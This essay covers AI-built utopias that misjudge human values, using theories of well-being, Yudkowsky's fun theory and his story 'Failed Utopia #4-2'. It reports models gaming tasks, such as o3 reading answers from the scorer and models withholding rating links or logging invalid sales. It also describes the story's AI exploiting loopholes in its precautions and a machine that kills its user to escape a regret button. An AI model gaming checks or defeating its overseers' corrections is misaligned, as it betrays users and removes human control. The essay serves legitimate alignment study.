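# Utopias Designed by AI That Misjudge What People Want, and What Fun Theory Says a Livable One Needs

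## What a designed paradise is and what makes a life go well

A utopia is an imagined world that its author means to be much better than ours, whether or not people would like living in it. Writers have described utopias for centuries, usually ones built by humans. In a newer kind of story, the builder is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at every intellectual task. The AI sincerely tries to make a paradise and has the power to do so, but the people living in it find it strange, stifling or unbearable.

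People usually compare such an AI to a genie who grants a wish as spoken rather than as meant. Its makers might write its goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and the system looks for the actions that lead to the highest score. Anything the rule leaves out has no effect on the score, so the system will give it up for even a small gain in what the rule includes. If the goal is to maximize the number of hours in which people report feeling happy, the system will preserve privacy, friendship and choice only as far as they raise that number.

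Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist whose "fun theory" is the best-known attempt to say what a livable paradise needs. According to the guide to his posts on LessWrong, the web forum he founded, a galaxy that an optimizer had remade to fit a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be worthless. A paradise that misjudges people comes instead from a goal that includes something people value but omits the rest. LessWrong's reference entry *Fun Theory* uses pleasure as its example. An optimizer for pleasure alone would arrive at wireheading, which means producing satisfaction by acting directly on the brain's reward system instead of on the world. Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" is about a wish for happiness that goes wrong.

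Yudkowsky also gave the subject the word *eutopia*, for a world that really is better to live in, as opposed to one that only sounds good. *Eutopia is Scary* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes utopia as "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull" and argues that a real eutopia would alarm a visitor from the present. A dystopia is an imagined world that its author means to be much worse than ours. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) treats utopia and dystopia as closely related, because a libertarian can write about a paradise without government or a hell of regulation and finish either one with the same opinions. People can also disagree about which label fits a world. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the rulers consider it a success that drugs and conditioning keep everyone content, while most readers find this a nightmare.

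### Three accounts of a good life

Deciding who is right about Huxley's world requires a view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being, meaning what is good for someone in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something that is good only as a means to something else. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, also distinguishes well-being from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good and benefit the people it helps, but whether it also benefits the giver is a separate question.

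The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families in 1984, and most philosophers still use his classification. One example can test all three. Ruth is sixty and content. She believes that her husband loves her, that her friends enjoy her company and that strangers read her novels. In fact, her husband stays for her money, pays the friends and buys up the novels himself. He has kept up the pretence for thirty years, and she will never suspect it.

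Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist must say that Ruth has lost nothing, since her days feel exactly as they would if her beliefs were true. Many people find that hard to accept, but a hedonist can reasonably ask how anything could benefit Ruth if she never enjoyed it. Crisp suggests that hedonists do best to admit that such cases seem to count against their view, and then explain why. He has in mind Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. People get more pleasure out of friendship when they value it for more than the pleasure, so a hedonist should expect them to be repelled by false friendship.

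Another objection to hedonism matters more if a machine does the calculation. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. Crisp asks the reader to imagine a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels one very faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. Many people say they would refuse it however long it lasted. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by adding quality to the measure, so that no amount of animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. His critics reply that if nobility makes Shakespeare better, then something other than pleasantness makes lives good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. An AI with Bentham's measure as its goal would have strong reason to prefer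 oysters, which need few resources and are hard to upset.

Desire theory is the view that a life goes well when the person's desires are in fact fulfilled. Ruth wanted a husband who loved her and does not have one, so her desire is unfulfilled even though she feels satisfied. Desire theory owes much of its standing to economists, who could not measure pleasure directly but could observe what people chose. An AI with a record of everyone's choices could also rely on those choices instead of measuring pleasure.

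The desire theory needs a good deal of repair, and Crisp works through several cases that show why. If only present desires count, then a boy who holds a gun to his own head to punish his mother for not letting him go to a nightclub is best off pulling the trigger. Adding up fulfilled desires over a whole life avoids that result but fails in a case of Parfit's, in which a drug gives no pleasure and creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and endless supply always satisfies. Taking the drug would increase the total of fulfilled desires every day, yet nobody has a reason to start. So the theorist gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life, such as the desire not to be an addict. That version still faces the case of an orphan raised for the monastery, who turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. His wish to stay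 looks like an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting his wants to what is available.

The last revision of the desire theory counts the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts. John Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician is a problem even for this version. Fully informed, she wants above everything to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Crisp agrees with Aristotle that we desire things because we think them good, and he does not think desire could be what makes them good.

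Objective list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Ruth has no real friends and does not know the main facts of her own life, so she is badly off on most lists. Desire theorists reach the same verdict unless Ruth never cared about the truth and wanted only to feel loved. In that case they must call her life a success, while objective list theorists still hold that she is worse off without real friends and knowledge of her own life.

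Critics call such lists elitist because they count things as good for people who may find them tedious. One answer is a hybrid theory, in which friendship or knowledge improves a life only if the person enjoys or wants it. Crisp also points out that a list can include autonomy, meaning control over one's own life, and that a theory of what is good for people doesn't give anyone permission to force it on them. A guardian AI is a superintelligence that protects or governs people for their own good. So even if its makers had the correct list, they would still need a separate argument for imposing it.

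These families of theories overlap more than their names suggest. If a pleasure is just an experience that someone wants to continue, hedonism comes close to desire theory. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's scheme and replaces it with a larger classification. Crisp suspects that the real dispute is between hedonism and objective list theories.

### Wanting, liking and endorsing

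Parfit's drug example also shows that wanting, liking and endorsing are different attitudes, though they usually occur together. The addict wants the drug every morning but does not like it, since it gives him no pleasure. To endorse one's life or desires is to approve of them on reflection, and the addict does not endorse his desire for the drug, because he would rather never have started.

Someone may also endorse what she does not like. Yudkowsky's standard example is the Christian heaven of endless hymns. Believers are supposed to enjoy worship, so none of them can say that an eternity of it sounds dull. According to the summary of his opening post, *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, people think they should enjoy various activities that they don't. Someone may also like what she does not endorse, as when a cruel joke makes her laugh and leaves her ashamed.

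An AI could therefore satisfy one of these attitudes completely and miss the others. If it measured wanting by what people reach for, it would supply Parfit's drug. If it measured liking, it would stimulate the brain's reward system directly. If it asked people what they approve of and built that, it might give them the hymns. Fun theory relies on endorsement. According to the guide on LessWrong, its arguments come down to whether you would actually want a given future "on reflection", for yourself and for others. Ruth's case shows why the reflection has to be informed. She likes her life and would endorse it if asked, but her endorsement counts for very little because she is mistaken about what her life is.

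### The complaint that perfect worlds sound unlivable

Critics of utopian writing noticed decades ago that nobody seems to want to live in a utopia. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), made this case in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* on 20 December 1943, in an essay now known as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". He finds the Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat, and Christmas comes only once a year. H. G. Wells's future societies have got rid of war, dirt, disease and overwork. Everybody wants those things gone, but Orwell doubts that anybody wants to live in the world that remains. He thinks even Jonathan Swift fails to make a utopia appealing. The Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, are dreary and, like the citizens of other utopias, "are chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". Orwell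 also observes that Christian writers can describe hell in detail but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

Orwell argues that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief. Overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest. He compares the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. They take something that was valuable because it was temporary and make it permanent. He concludes that the real aim of socialism is human brotherhood, with happiness at most a by-product, and that nobody should try to describe the good society in detail.

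All of this evidence comes from books. It is good evidence that writers cannot make lasting happiness convincing, but much weaker evidence that people would be unhappy in the worlds described, since a life without disasters may be dull to read about and pleasant to live. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, on Cold Takes, that the problem is mostly in the description. Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to portray people living in very different ways, and alien because anything far from the present puts many readers off. Yudkowsky thinks the design itself is often at fault, because utopian writers picture the moment of good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") when they should picture an ordinary day ten years later.

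### Fun theory and its rivals

Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes Yudkowsky, who never attended college, as a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence. He is now best known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but his interest in paradise is nearly as old as his interest in that danger. In *Fun Theory*, dated 25 January 2002, he said that eternal life would not be boring and that "blissing out" the brain's pleasure center is not the highest form of existence. He later marked that page as obsolete and pointed readers to a longer series of posts, which he opened with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" on 17 December 2008 and summed up in "31 Laws of Fun" on 26 January 2009. The series, which has 26 posts according to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, came out on Overcoming Bias, a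 blog he had written with Robin Hanson since November 2006. According to the EA Forum, he moved his writing to LessWrong when he founded it in March 2009.

Yudkowsky wrote the posts partly to answer opponents of life extension, and sometimes of progress in general, who argue that a future without hardship would be endlessly boring. He feared that people who cannot picture a future worth living in will not work for one. He also used the theory to answer believers who say that God permits suffering for the sake of freedom and self-reliance, arguing that the present world is badly designed even by those standards.

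His view is that a good world must keep challenge, novelty, growth and control over one's own life. Other writers would build differently:

- David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, would change people instead of the world. His forecast for the year 3000, which Qualia Computing's *Mental Health as an EA Cause* (2017) reprints, is genetically engineered well-being far richer than today's peak experiences.
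- Defenders of a guardian AI think that people could live well under a benevolent superintelligence that runs things better than they can.
- Others would let people choose among many worlds, because, as the essayist Brian Tomasik observes, one person's utopia may be far from another's.
- The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what purpose people could find in a "solved world", where no practical end needs human effort, and thinks that such lives could still be very good.

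These views disagree on four questions. The first is whether satisfaction lasts. If the effect of good changes on how people feel fades over time, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation, then better surroundings may achieve little and Pearce's case is stronger. The second is whether experiences must be real, on which hedonists disagree with almost everyone else. The third is whether companions must be real, or whether an AI could make Ruth a husband who pleased her just as well, without deceiving her. The fourth is whether a world that feels alien is therefore wrong. The feeling might be a sign that the designer has left out something people need, or it might be status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way.

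## "Failed Utopia #4-2": a wish for happiness that goes wrong

Yudkowsky published "Failed Utopia #4-2" on 21 January 2009, near the end of his posts on fun theory, and later said he wrote it in one night. A man named Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell, where he falls too slowly when he moves. He has lost fat, his scars have faded, and a fingertip he lost to a knife years ago has grown back. His wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman sits in the corner, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met. Then a withered old figure appears and tells him a fairy tale.

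In the tale, a fool who was "very nearly wise" finds a lamp with an infant genie inside and decides to raise it himself. He teaches it that hard work does people more good than unearned wealth and that love outlasts possessions. His only wish is for people to be happy, because he thinks this wish contains all the others. The genie innocently asks about drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, and the fool gives it 107 precautions for granting the wish. It grows up in about three hours, sooner than he expected. The genie is a self-improving AI, and the withered figure is how it has chosen to appear to Stephen.

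The AI has ended Stephen's ageing and made his body repair itself. Guards in the air prevent lethal violence. He can thrive on cake and cookies, and his body can feel more pleasure. He and his neighbours will have to reinvent science and technology, in a mild climate where food is easy to gather. The AI has also concluded that men and women can make each other only "somewhat happy", because what each wants is too far from what the other is. So it moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere very far away, which readers took to be Venus. The men get the *verthandi*, conscious women the AI made to suit them. The women get new partners too, but the AI doesn't describe them. Stephen will not see his wife Helen or his daughter Lisa for decades, and the AI expects Helen to be unfaithful long before then. It predicts that humanity will be considerably happier after about a week.

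Stephen asks the AI to die. It answers that about 89.8% of humanity has now made the same request, and that it must shut down when the figure reaches 90%. Moments later it vanishes and leaves everything as it is. Stephen walks out onto the new grass of Mars and vomits.

### What the precautions stopped and what they let through

The story describes only a few of the 107 precautions, and each of those works as the fool intended but fails to protect Stephen.

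The AI may not lie. It can't tell Stephen that Helen is dead or that he chose to come, and it could never keep up a deception for thirty years, as Ruth's husband did. But it can carry out a plan without asking anyone and explain it honestly afterwards. It also may not leave people with the false impression that they understand something. It thinks the words "Artificial Intelligence" would do that to Stephen, so it calls itself a genie. The woman uses the words instead, which breaks no rule because the AI did not choose for her to say them.

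The AI is not allowed to arrange people's lives, so nobody on Mars follows a script, and Stephen is free to reject the woman. But the AI has chosen where he lives, who else is there, what tools he starts with and how long he must wait before he can travel. It does not need a script because it can predict what most people will do under those conditions.

The fool cared most about the ban on altering minds. It rules out wireheading, and it stops the AI from editing Stephen's desires until he no longer misses Helen. But it also leads to the cruellest part of the plan. The AI cannot make men and women suit each other perfectly without changing their minds, so it replaces their partners instead, and no precaution forbids making new minds to order. The ban also doesn't stop the AI from changing what Stephen wants slowly, without touching his brain. One reader pointed out that by the time the two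 planets could build spacecraft, their inhabitants would probably be too happy to want each other back.

The shutdown rule stops the AI but does not undo anything it has done. Some readers asked why the fool hadn't set the threshold at 50%, or made the AI put everything back first. Others were puzzled that an AI able to predict every human argument hadn't foreseen its own shutdown and picked a less hated plan. One commenter suggested that the shutdown was a plain rule with no score attached, so the AI had no reason to avoid it or seek it. If the fool had made the AI value shutting down highly, the AI would have had a reason to make people hate it as quickly as possible.

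Yudkowsky had described a similar trap in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets the result its user specified. The machine has a Regret Button, and it gives a very low score to any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam crushes the user as he reaches for the button, and because he never presses it, that future scores very well.

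### What the maker got wrong

When Stephen protests, the AI tells him that it knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the consequences, and that they would not have chosen happiness with 107 exceptions. "I know all this already," it says, "but I was not programmed to care." It adds that it does not want to be different.

That last remark explains why more intelligence doesn't help. An AI has a picture of the world, which includes what people want, and a goal, which determines how it acts on that picture. As the AI gets smarter, the picture gets better, but it would still judge a kinder goal by the goal it already has. This AI would reject Stephen's values because adopting them wouldn't make people happier. Yudkowsky has proposed elsewhere that an AI should aim at roughly what people would wish for if they knew more. The AI in the story has worked out what they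 would wish for but doesn't act on it.

The fool's basic mistake was choosing a single goal and expecting the rest to come with it. He taught the AI about love, but only as a fact about what makes people happy. An AI that values love only as a source of happiness will replace one love with another whenever the second would bring more happiness.

The fool tried to protect everything else with prohibitions. A prohibition covers only methods that somebody has already thought of, and it doesn't include the reason for banning them. He presumably banned tampering with minds because he thought people's wants should be their own. An AI that shared this concern would have hesitated to put Stephen in surroundings likely to make him forget his wife. This AI had only the ban, so it looked for methods the ban didn't cover. Some readers responded by proposing more precautions, and another compared them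 to shipbuilders who lose a ship with 7,000 hulls and plan one with 7,001.

The fool also gave no weight to people's refusal. He knew that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy, which is a good reason to discount their objections somewhat but a poor reason to ignore them. The AI admits that Stephen is not mistaken "in any real sense" and goes ahead anyway. Giving refusal even a little weight might have ruled out a plan that nearly nine in ten people hated at once. The designer would still have to decide when to count the objections, because very few might remain a month later.

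Finally, the AI treats loved ones as replaceable. It chooses the verthandi over Helen because the verthandi will make Stephen happier. But Stephen made promises to Helen herself, and he cares what happens to her whether or not it makes him happy. Lisa's case is starker, since the AI doesn't even offer him a substitute daughter. Whether a made-to-order companion could ever replace someone like Helen is disputed, but the AI never considers that the answer might be no.

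### How much one omission can cost

Eight days after the story, Yudkowsky published the general argument behind it in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He holds that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. His claim about the *Complexity of value* is that an AI built to act rightly without learning anything more from people would need to contain a large amount of information about what is right. *Value is Fragile* goes further by addressing what happens when a designer leaves some of that information out.

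Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind with every human value except boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another has all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He is unsure whether this last mind is possible.

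Suppose a good future has ten equally important components. If their contributions add up, a future that scores zero on one of them keeps nine tenths of its worth. If they multiply, that future is worth nothing. The components in Yudkowsky's examples behave much more like factors in a product, since a discovery that nobody experiences seems to be worth nothing. A powerful optimizer is also likely to push any component omitted from its goal to zero.

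Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because most possible minds would lack human boredom. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for steady novelty for its own sake. An efficient searcher tries alternatives for a while and then sticks with the best it has found.

Yudkowsky concedes that omitting some values would do less damage, and his own story seems to be an example. Life on Mars still has health, work, discovery and conscious people who love each other.

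The strongest objection comes from the AI researcher Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. She points out that all the standard examples of an AI getting human values wrong leave out a whole component, a mistake people make when listing values from memory. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on many faces rarely produces one without them, although its faces may be slightly off in many small ways. An AI that learned what human flourishing looks like might likewise be a little wrong about everything and still build a world we would recognise as wonderful.

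Grace also questions the assumption that the AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. She notes that corporations and many other powerful things already don't share broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep them more or less in check.

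Her second point applies directly to the story. The fool's AI grows up in three hours and has remade the solar system before anyone can object. If it had taken thirty years, its makers would have heard the objections while they could still change its goal. Her first point is less secure. A reader of her post replied that a strong optimizer would look for errors in its own model of morality and exploit them, much as people can find images that fool an image classifier. Small errors might then matter a great deal. How much they matter depends on how hard the AI optimizes, and neither side has measured this. Together, these points make fragility a serious worry about a very powerful AI whose goal nobody can change any more, but a much weaker one about AI in general.

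Yudkowsky no longer expects an AI to get human values almost right. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call the future that lacks only novelty implausible. They think engineers skilled enough to give an AI every good value except one would almost surely be able to stop it from going ahead too soon.

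### What readers made of it

Many readers liked the world in the story. One called it "an epic improvement", since nobody on Mars ages or dies by violence, everyone gets a devoted partner, and families can reunite in a few decades. Another asked whether people would prefer it to living in 2009 forever, with old age and poverty. Yudkowsky found this reaction a bit shocking and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He also admitted that he would probably press a button that swapped the real world for this one, because people are dying now and the swap would give humanity time to build a better AI. He added that most programmers as careless as the fool would get everyone killed.

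The two sides mostly used different baselines. The new world does well compared with 2009 but is an enormous waste compared with what such a powerful AI could have done. One reader proposed the word "mehtopia" for such a world. Some disagreement remains even when the baseline is fixed. When a reader asked what Stephen would think after a year or a decade, another replied that he would think the way a wirehead does. On that view, his later contentment is not evidence that the plan was good.

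Other readers objected to how the story portrays women. It seems to assume that everyone is heterosexual and that men have no use for women except romance. One reader wrote that a five-year-old would ask about his friends who are girls, yet neither Stephen nor the AI mentions a female colleague or friend. Defenders answered that Stephen is in shock, that the scene lasts perhaps ten minutes, and that the AI's plan is supposed to be wrong. Yudkowsky said he had imagined the verthandi as individuals with different personalities, whom some men would reject, and conceded that the story leaves unclear what happened to people who aren't heterosexual.

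Shock explains Stephen's silence better than it explains the AI's plan. An AI that understands people completely would know how much friends, sisters and daughters matter. Either it decided that better romance outweighs losing all of them, which is hard to believe even if only happiness counts, or Yudkowsky, who wrote the story in one night, overlooked them.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

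Another group of commenters objected to the idea of a wish-granting machine that gets wishes wrong. Interpreting even the literal meaning of an English sentence takes a great deal of knowledge about speakers and context, so they argued that an AI that could do this would also grasp the intended meaning, unless someone deliberately built it to stop at the literal words. This is a good objection to stories in which a genie misunderstands, but it doesn't apply to this one, because Yudkowsky's AI understands Stephen perfectly and acts on a goal it received before it understood anything.

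Experiments with language models are now relevant to both halves of that distinction. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about what speakers mean, some using dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. On the English dialogue, the best model, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, scored 78% on humour and 95% on irony, while ten native speakers averaged 66% and 85%. Most of the other models did worse than the humans, and when models made mistakes, they chose the literal reading more often than people did.

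In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), 313 people and 25 models interpreted sentences containing "if". People adjust to context, so they usually take "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" to mean also that you won't be paid if you don't mow it. Most models either kept to strict logic or read every "if" as "if and only if". So the commenters were right about the best systems, but literal-mindedness is a more natural failing than they supposed.

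Today's models also differ from the fool's genie in the order in which they learn. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models pick up concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from human writing. A developer can then try to train a model to act on a concept it already has. But Carlsmith adds that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. Kaj Sotala (2015) had already given up a stronger view in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, claiming only that human values are harder to learn *and internalize* than most other concepts. Evidence since then suggests that internalizing them is the harder part.

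Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many gold rings as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. When asked separately what the user wanted, all the larger models answered every time that it was more than one ring. Yet Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single ring or other object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 to give. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave more. The result shows that a model can understand a request and still pursue a conflicting goal, but because the researchers supplied that goal, it doesn't show how often such goals arise unplanned.

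AI models do sometimes act in ways they can identify as contrary to the user's intention, at least on a small scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a fast program and instead wrote one that fetched the answer from the scoring system. When the evaluators asked whether this followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably judged its exploits to be what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may have been part of the problem there. On one task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

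In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the same behaviour in eight settings. In one, a customer-service model could improve its ratings by withholding the rating link from angry customers. In another, a sales model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. Every frontier model they tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. In four pairs of models, the version with further training by trial and reward did so 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. Forbidding the exploit, or giving the model a way to abandon the task, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

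## Fun theory on challenge, novelty and growth

The fool's genie worked from one wish and a list of prohibitions, which left out what people in a good world would do all day. Yudkowsky's fun theory tries to describe that, starting from an ordinary day ten years after the good news rather than from the moment people hear it.

It matters which day in a utopia people imagine, because they judge good news against their current life. A peasant who hears that she will never have to work again compares heaven with working in her field, but Yudkowsky suggests in *31 Laws of Fun* that she might enjoy it much less two months later. People who imagine that later day may still misjudge how they would feel once rested, because they imagine it with their current tastes and tiredness.

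### Challenge in place of drudgery

Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (2008) takes the promise that machines will do all the work to its logical conclusion. People with no work get bored and play computer games, then get software to play the difficult parts for them. One programmer is now making the game harder while another makes it easier, so it would be simpler to make it easy from the start. Eventually everybody stares at a screen that says "YOU WIN". The parody game *Progress Quest*, whose hero fights monsters and collects treasure with no help from the player, already comes close, and one reader nominated it as the ideal game for the far future.

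The mistake in this reasoning is the assumption that people play to collect gold and points. They mostly want to play, and they need some chance of failing. Yudkowsky concludes that futurists should stop promising to eliminate work and aim instead to remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work.

Some of his readers who played such games saw it differently. One had spent just over 1,000 hours on *World of Warcraft*, an online fantasy game, and attributed its appeal to clear goals, visible progress and a trickle of rewards that seemed "akin to wireheading". Strategy kept the game interesting, but unskilled players liked it too. Another reader refused to play such games because they reward repetition, and preferred games that are extremely hard to win. The 2008 post *Fun in class, in sex?*, on the game designer Raph Koster's website, raises the broader objection that if all fun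 came from mastering skills, students would chase top marks even in badly taught courses, and nobody could explain why sex is fun. So challenge is probably one source of fun among several. Yudkowsky's argument still holds because it needs only the weaker claim that a life without challenge is missing something important.

He also distinguishes goals that are good to reach from goals that are good to pursue. Curing cancer is good to reach. A researcher who had worked on a cure for twenty years should still buy one from an alien superintelligence for thirty dollars, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the research. But a goal like that leaves nothing to do once it is met, so a very long life needs goals whose value lies in how things unfold over time. One reader objected that a good enough present state already includes the past, because people carry it in their memories.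 Yudkowsky thinks someone who ran a race has something more than someone with implanted memories of winning it, even though their present states are the same.

### Novelty and the speed of learning

A challenge stops being one when you have mastered it. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that he finds horrifying. Peer, a human mind running on a computer, has written comic operas, proved theorems and spent 67 years studying the brain. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and is perfectly happy, because he has altered himself to find the work fascinating. (A reader pointed out that Peer's software picks his hobbies at random, so he hasn't necessarily run out of better ones.)

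Yudkowsky could imagine carving one table leg if it taught him something, but the 162,329th teaches Peer nothing that the others didn't. Solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time teaches someone ideas such as parity and sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. The second cube is less fun because those ideas make it easier. Learning is fun, but it reduces the number of new ideas left to learn.

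Noughts and crosses can unfold in 255,168 ways, but a few rules of strategy cover all of them, and a child who has learned those rules will never lose again. How long a game stays fun therefore depends more on how many lessons it has to teach than on how many ways it can unfold. Draughts has about 500 billion billion positions and has kept people busy for whole lifetimes. In 2007, however, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues completed a computer proof that perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. A mind that could hold that whole proof would find draughts as dull as noughts and crosses.

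Suppose a mind learns one lesson a day, and that noughts and crosses contains five lessons and some deeper game 5,000. The simple game lasts five days and the deep one nearly fourteen years. A mind that learns ten times faster finishes them in half a day and 500 days. If those were the only games, the faster mind would be worse off. It is better off only if its intelligence also gives it access to more than ten times as many lessons, in games the slower mind could never have followed. In general, the fun lasts *F/r* days, where *F* is the number of lessons within a mind's reach and *r* is how many it learns each day, so getting smarter helps only if *F* increases by a larger factor than *r*.

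Yudkowsky bets that the number of ways to have fun grows faster than the size of the mind. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and he thinks humans have far more than four times as many ways to have fun. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size, though most are trivial or impossible. Even if the enjoyable ones grew only with the square of its size, he thinks there would be more than anybody could use up before moving on. He is guessing from a comparison of two species. In his earlier essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he admitted that showing this properly would take more mathematics than he had.

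Minds should grow, but at a moderate pace. Minds that grow too slowly run out of things to learn, while those that grow too fast can't connect new knowledge with what they already know, so their memories become a heap of unrelated facts. Even at a good pace, people would have to leave each level after exploring only a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky, who likes to kill every monster in a computer game before moving on, thinks this is as much tragedy as a better existence needs.

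The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that no pace of change would make living for ever bearable. Erler names him as a respected source for the common feeling that it would be unbearable (*Is there any point in worrying about the tedium of immortality?*). Williams discussed a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored and cold. If her character stays the same, everything that could matter to her has already happened. If it changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why she should care about the stranger she will become. Yudkowsky's answer is gradual change. A woman who keeps building on what she has learned is never a stranger to her recent self, even if she would be to her self of a thousand years earlier. Whether gradual change is enough depends on what you think survival requires.

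Yudkowsky also asks whether we could ever run out of things to learn, and looks for a hint in the Busy Beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that follow a short table of rules. The problem is to find the most steps a machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. For one to four states the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five the answer is 47,176,870, which an online collaboration proved in 2024, and for six it is too large to write out. No single method can find all the answers, so the sequence seems to need new ideas forever. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive, not conclusive, and concedes that nobody would want to spend eternity on it. One reader couldn't see why solving another random mathematical problem was any better than carving another table leg. This is a good objection, because an endless supply of novelty matters only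 if enough of it is worth having.

### Against repeating the best experience

If experiences had fixed scores that added up, variety would only lower the total. Suppose the best possible hour scores 100 and the next best scores 99. A thousand repetitions of the best hour would score 100,000, and any other thousand hours would score less. A mind without boredom would therefore replay its best experience forever.

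Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains why an intelligent agent can keep looking for something better without ever getting bored, contrary to what some people claim. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips. At first it puts much of its effort into finding better ways to make them, because it can use any improvement for a very long time. As improvements become harder to find, it shifts effort from research to manufacturing. Humans, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use contraception.

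Yudkowsky wants novelty in what people do with their lives, and it has to teach them something. Changing the colour of a few pixels in a video game doesn't make it a new game. Some things should never become boring, however often people do them. Nobody should tire of breathing, and it would be a disaster to get bored with changing one's mind in response to evidence.

Several readers doubted that this is what humans value. One pointed to people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still love it, and another to people who win money and status the same way year after year. A third observed that interest recovers, so strawberries every six months might stay delicious indefinitely. These are good reasons to think Yudkowsky wants more novelty than most people. But *Mario Kart* players face different opponents each time, and few of them would want to replay one identical race forever.

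A hedonist can accept all of this as a description of people today and still reject the conclusion. On this view, boredom is an unpleasant feeling that pushed our ancestors to keep looking for food and mates. It would serve no purpose in a world where nobody needs to search, so it could be removed. The thousandth repetition would then feel exactly as good as the first, and nobody would miss variety. One reader saw no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium, an imagined kind of matter that does nothing except feel pleasure, once we had met our obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere.

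Yudkowsky would gladly delete the tendency to drift back to a genetically set level of happiness, so he can't argue that feelings should be left alone. He also guesses that a mind could enjoy every roast goose as much as its first and still want to invent new dishes. He argues that the desire for novelty is different from the discomfort of boredom, and that removing the discomfort doesn't show that the desire was mistaken. He wouldn't choose to become a "happy blob", and he thinks reflective choices like this are the only guide anyone has.

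Some people may refuse to become the blob because, as the hedonist will say, they are imagining tedium it would never feel. But people can also understand that the blob would be content and still not want to be one. The disagreement is over whether that preference should count when satisfying it would make nobody feel better. Someone who thinks only feelings matter will say no, and Yudkowsky's argument does not refute that view.

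### Improvement, surprise and lasting consequences

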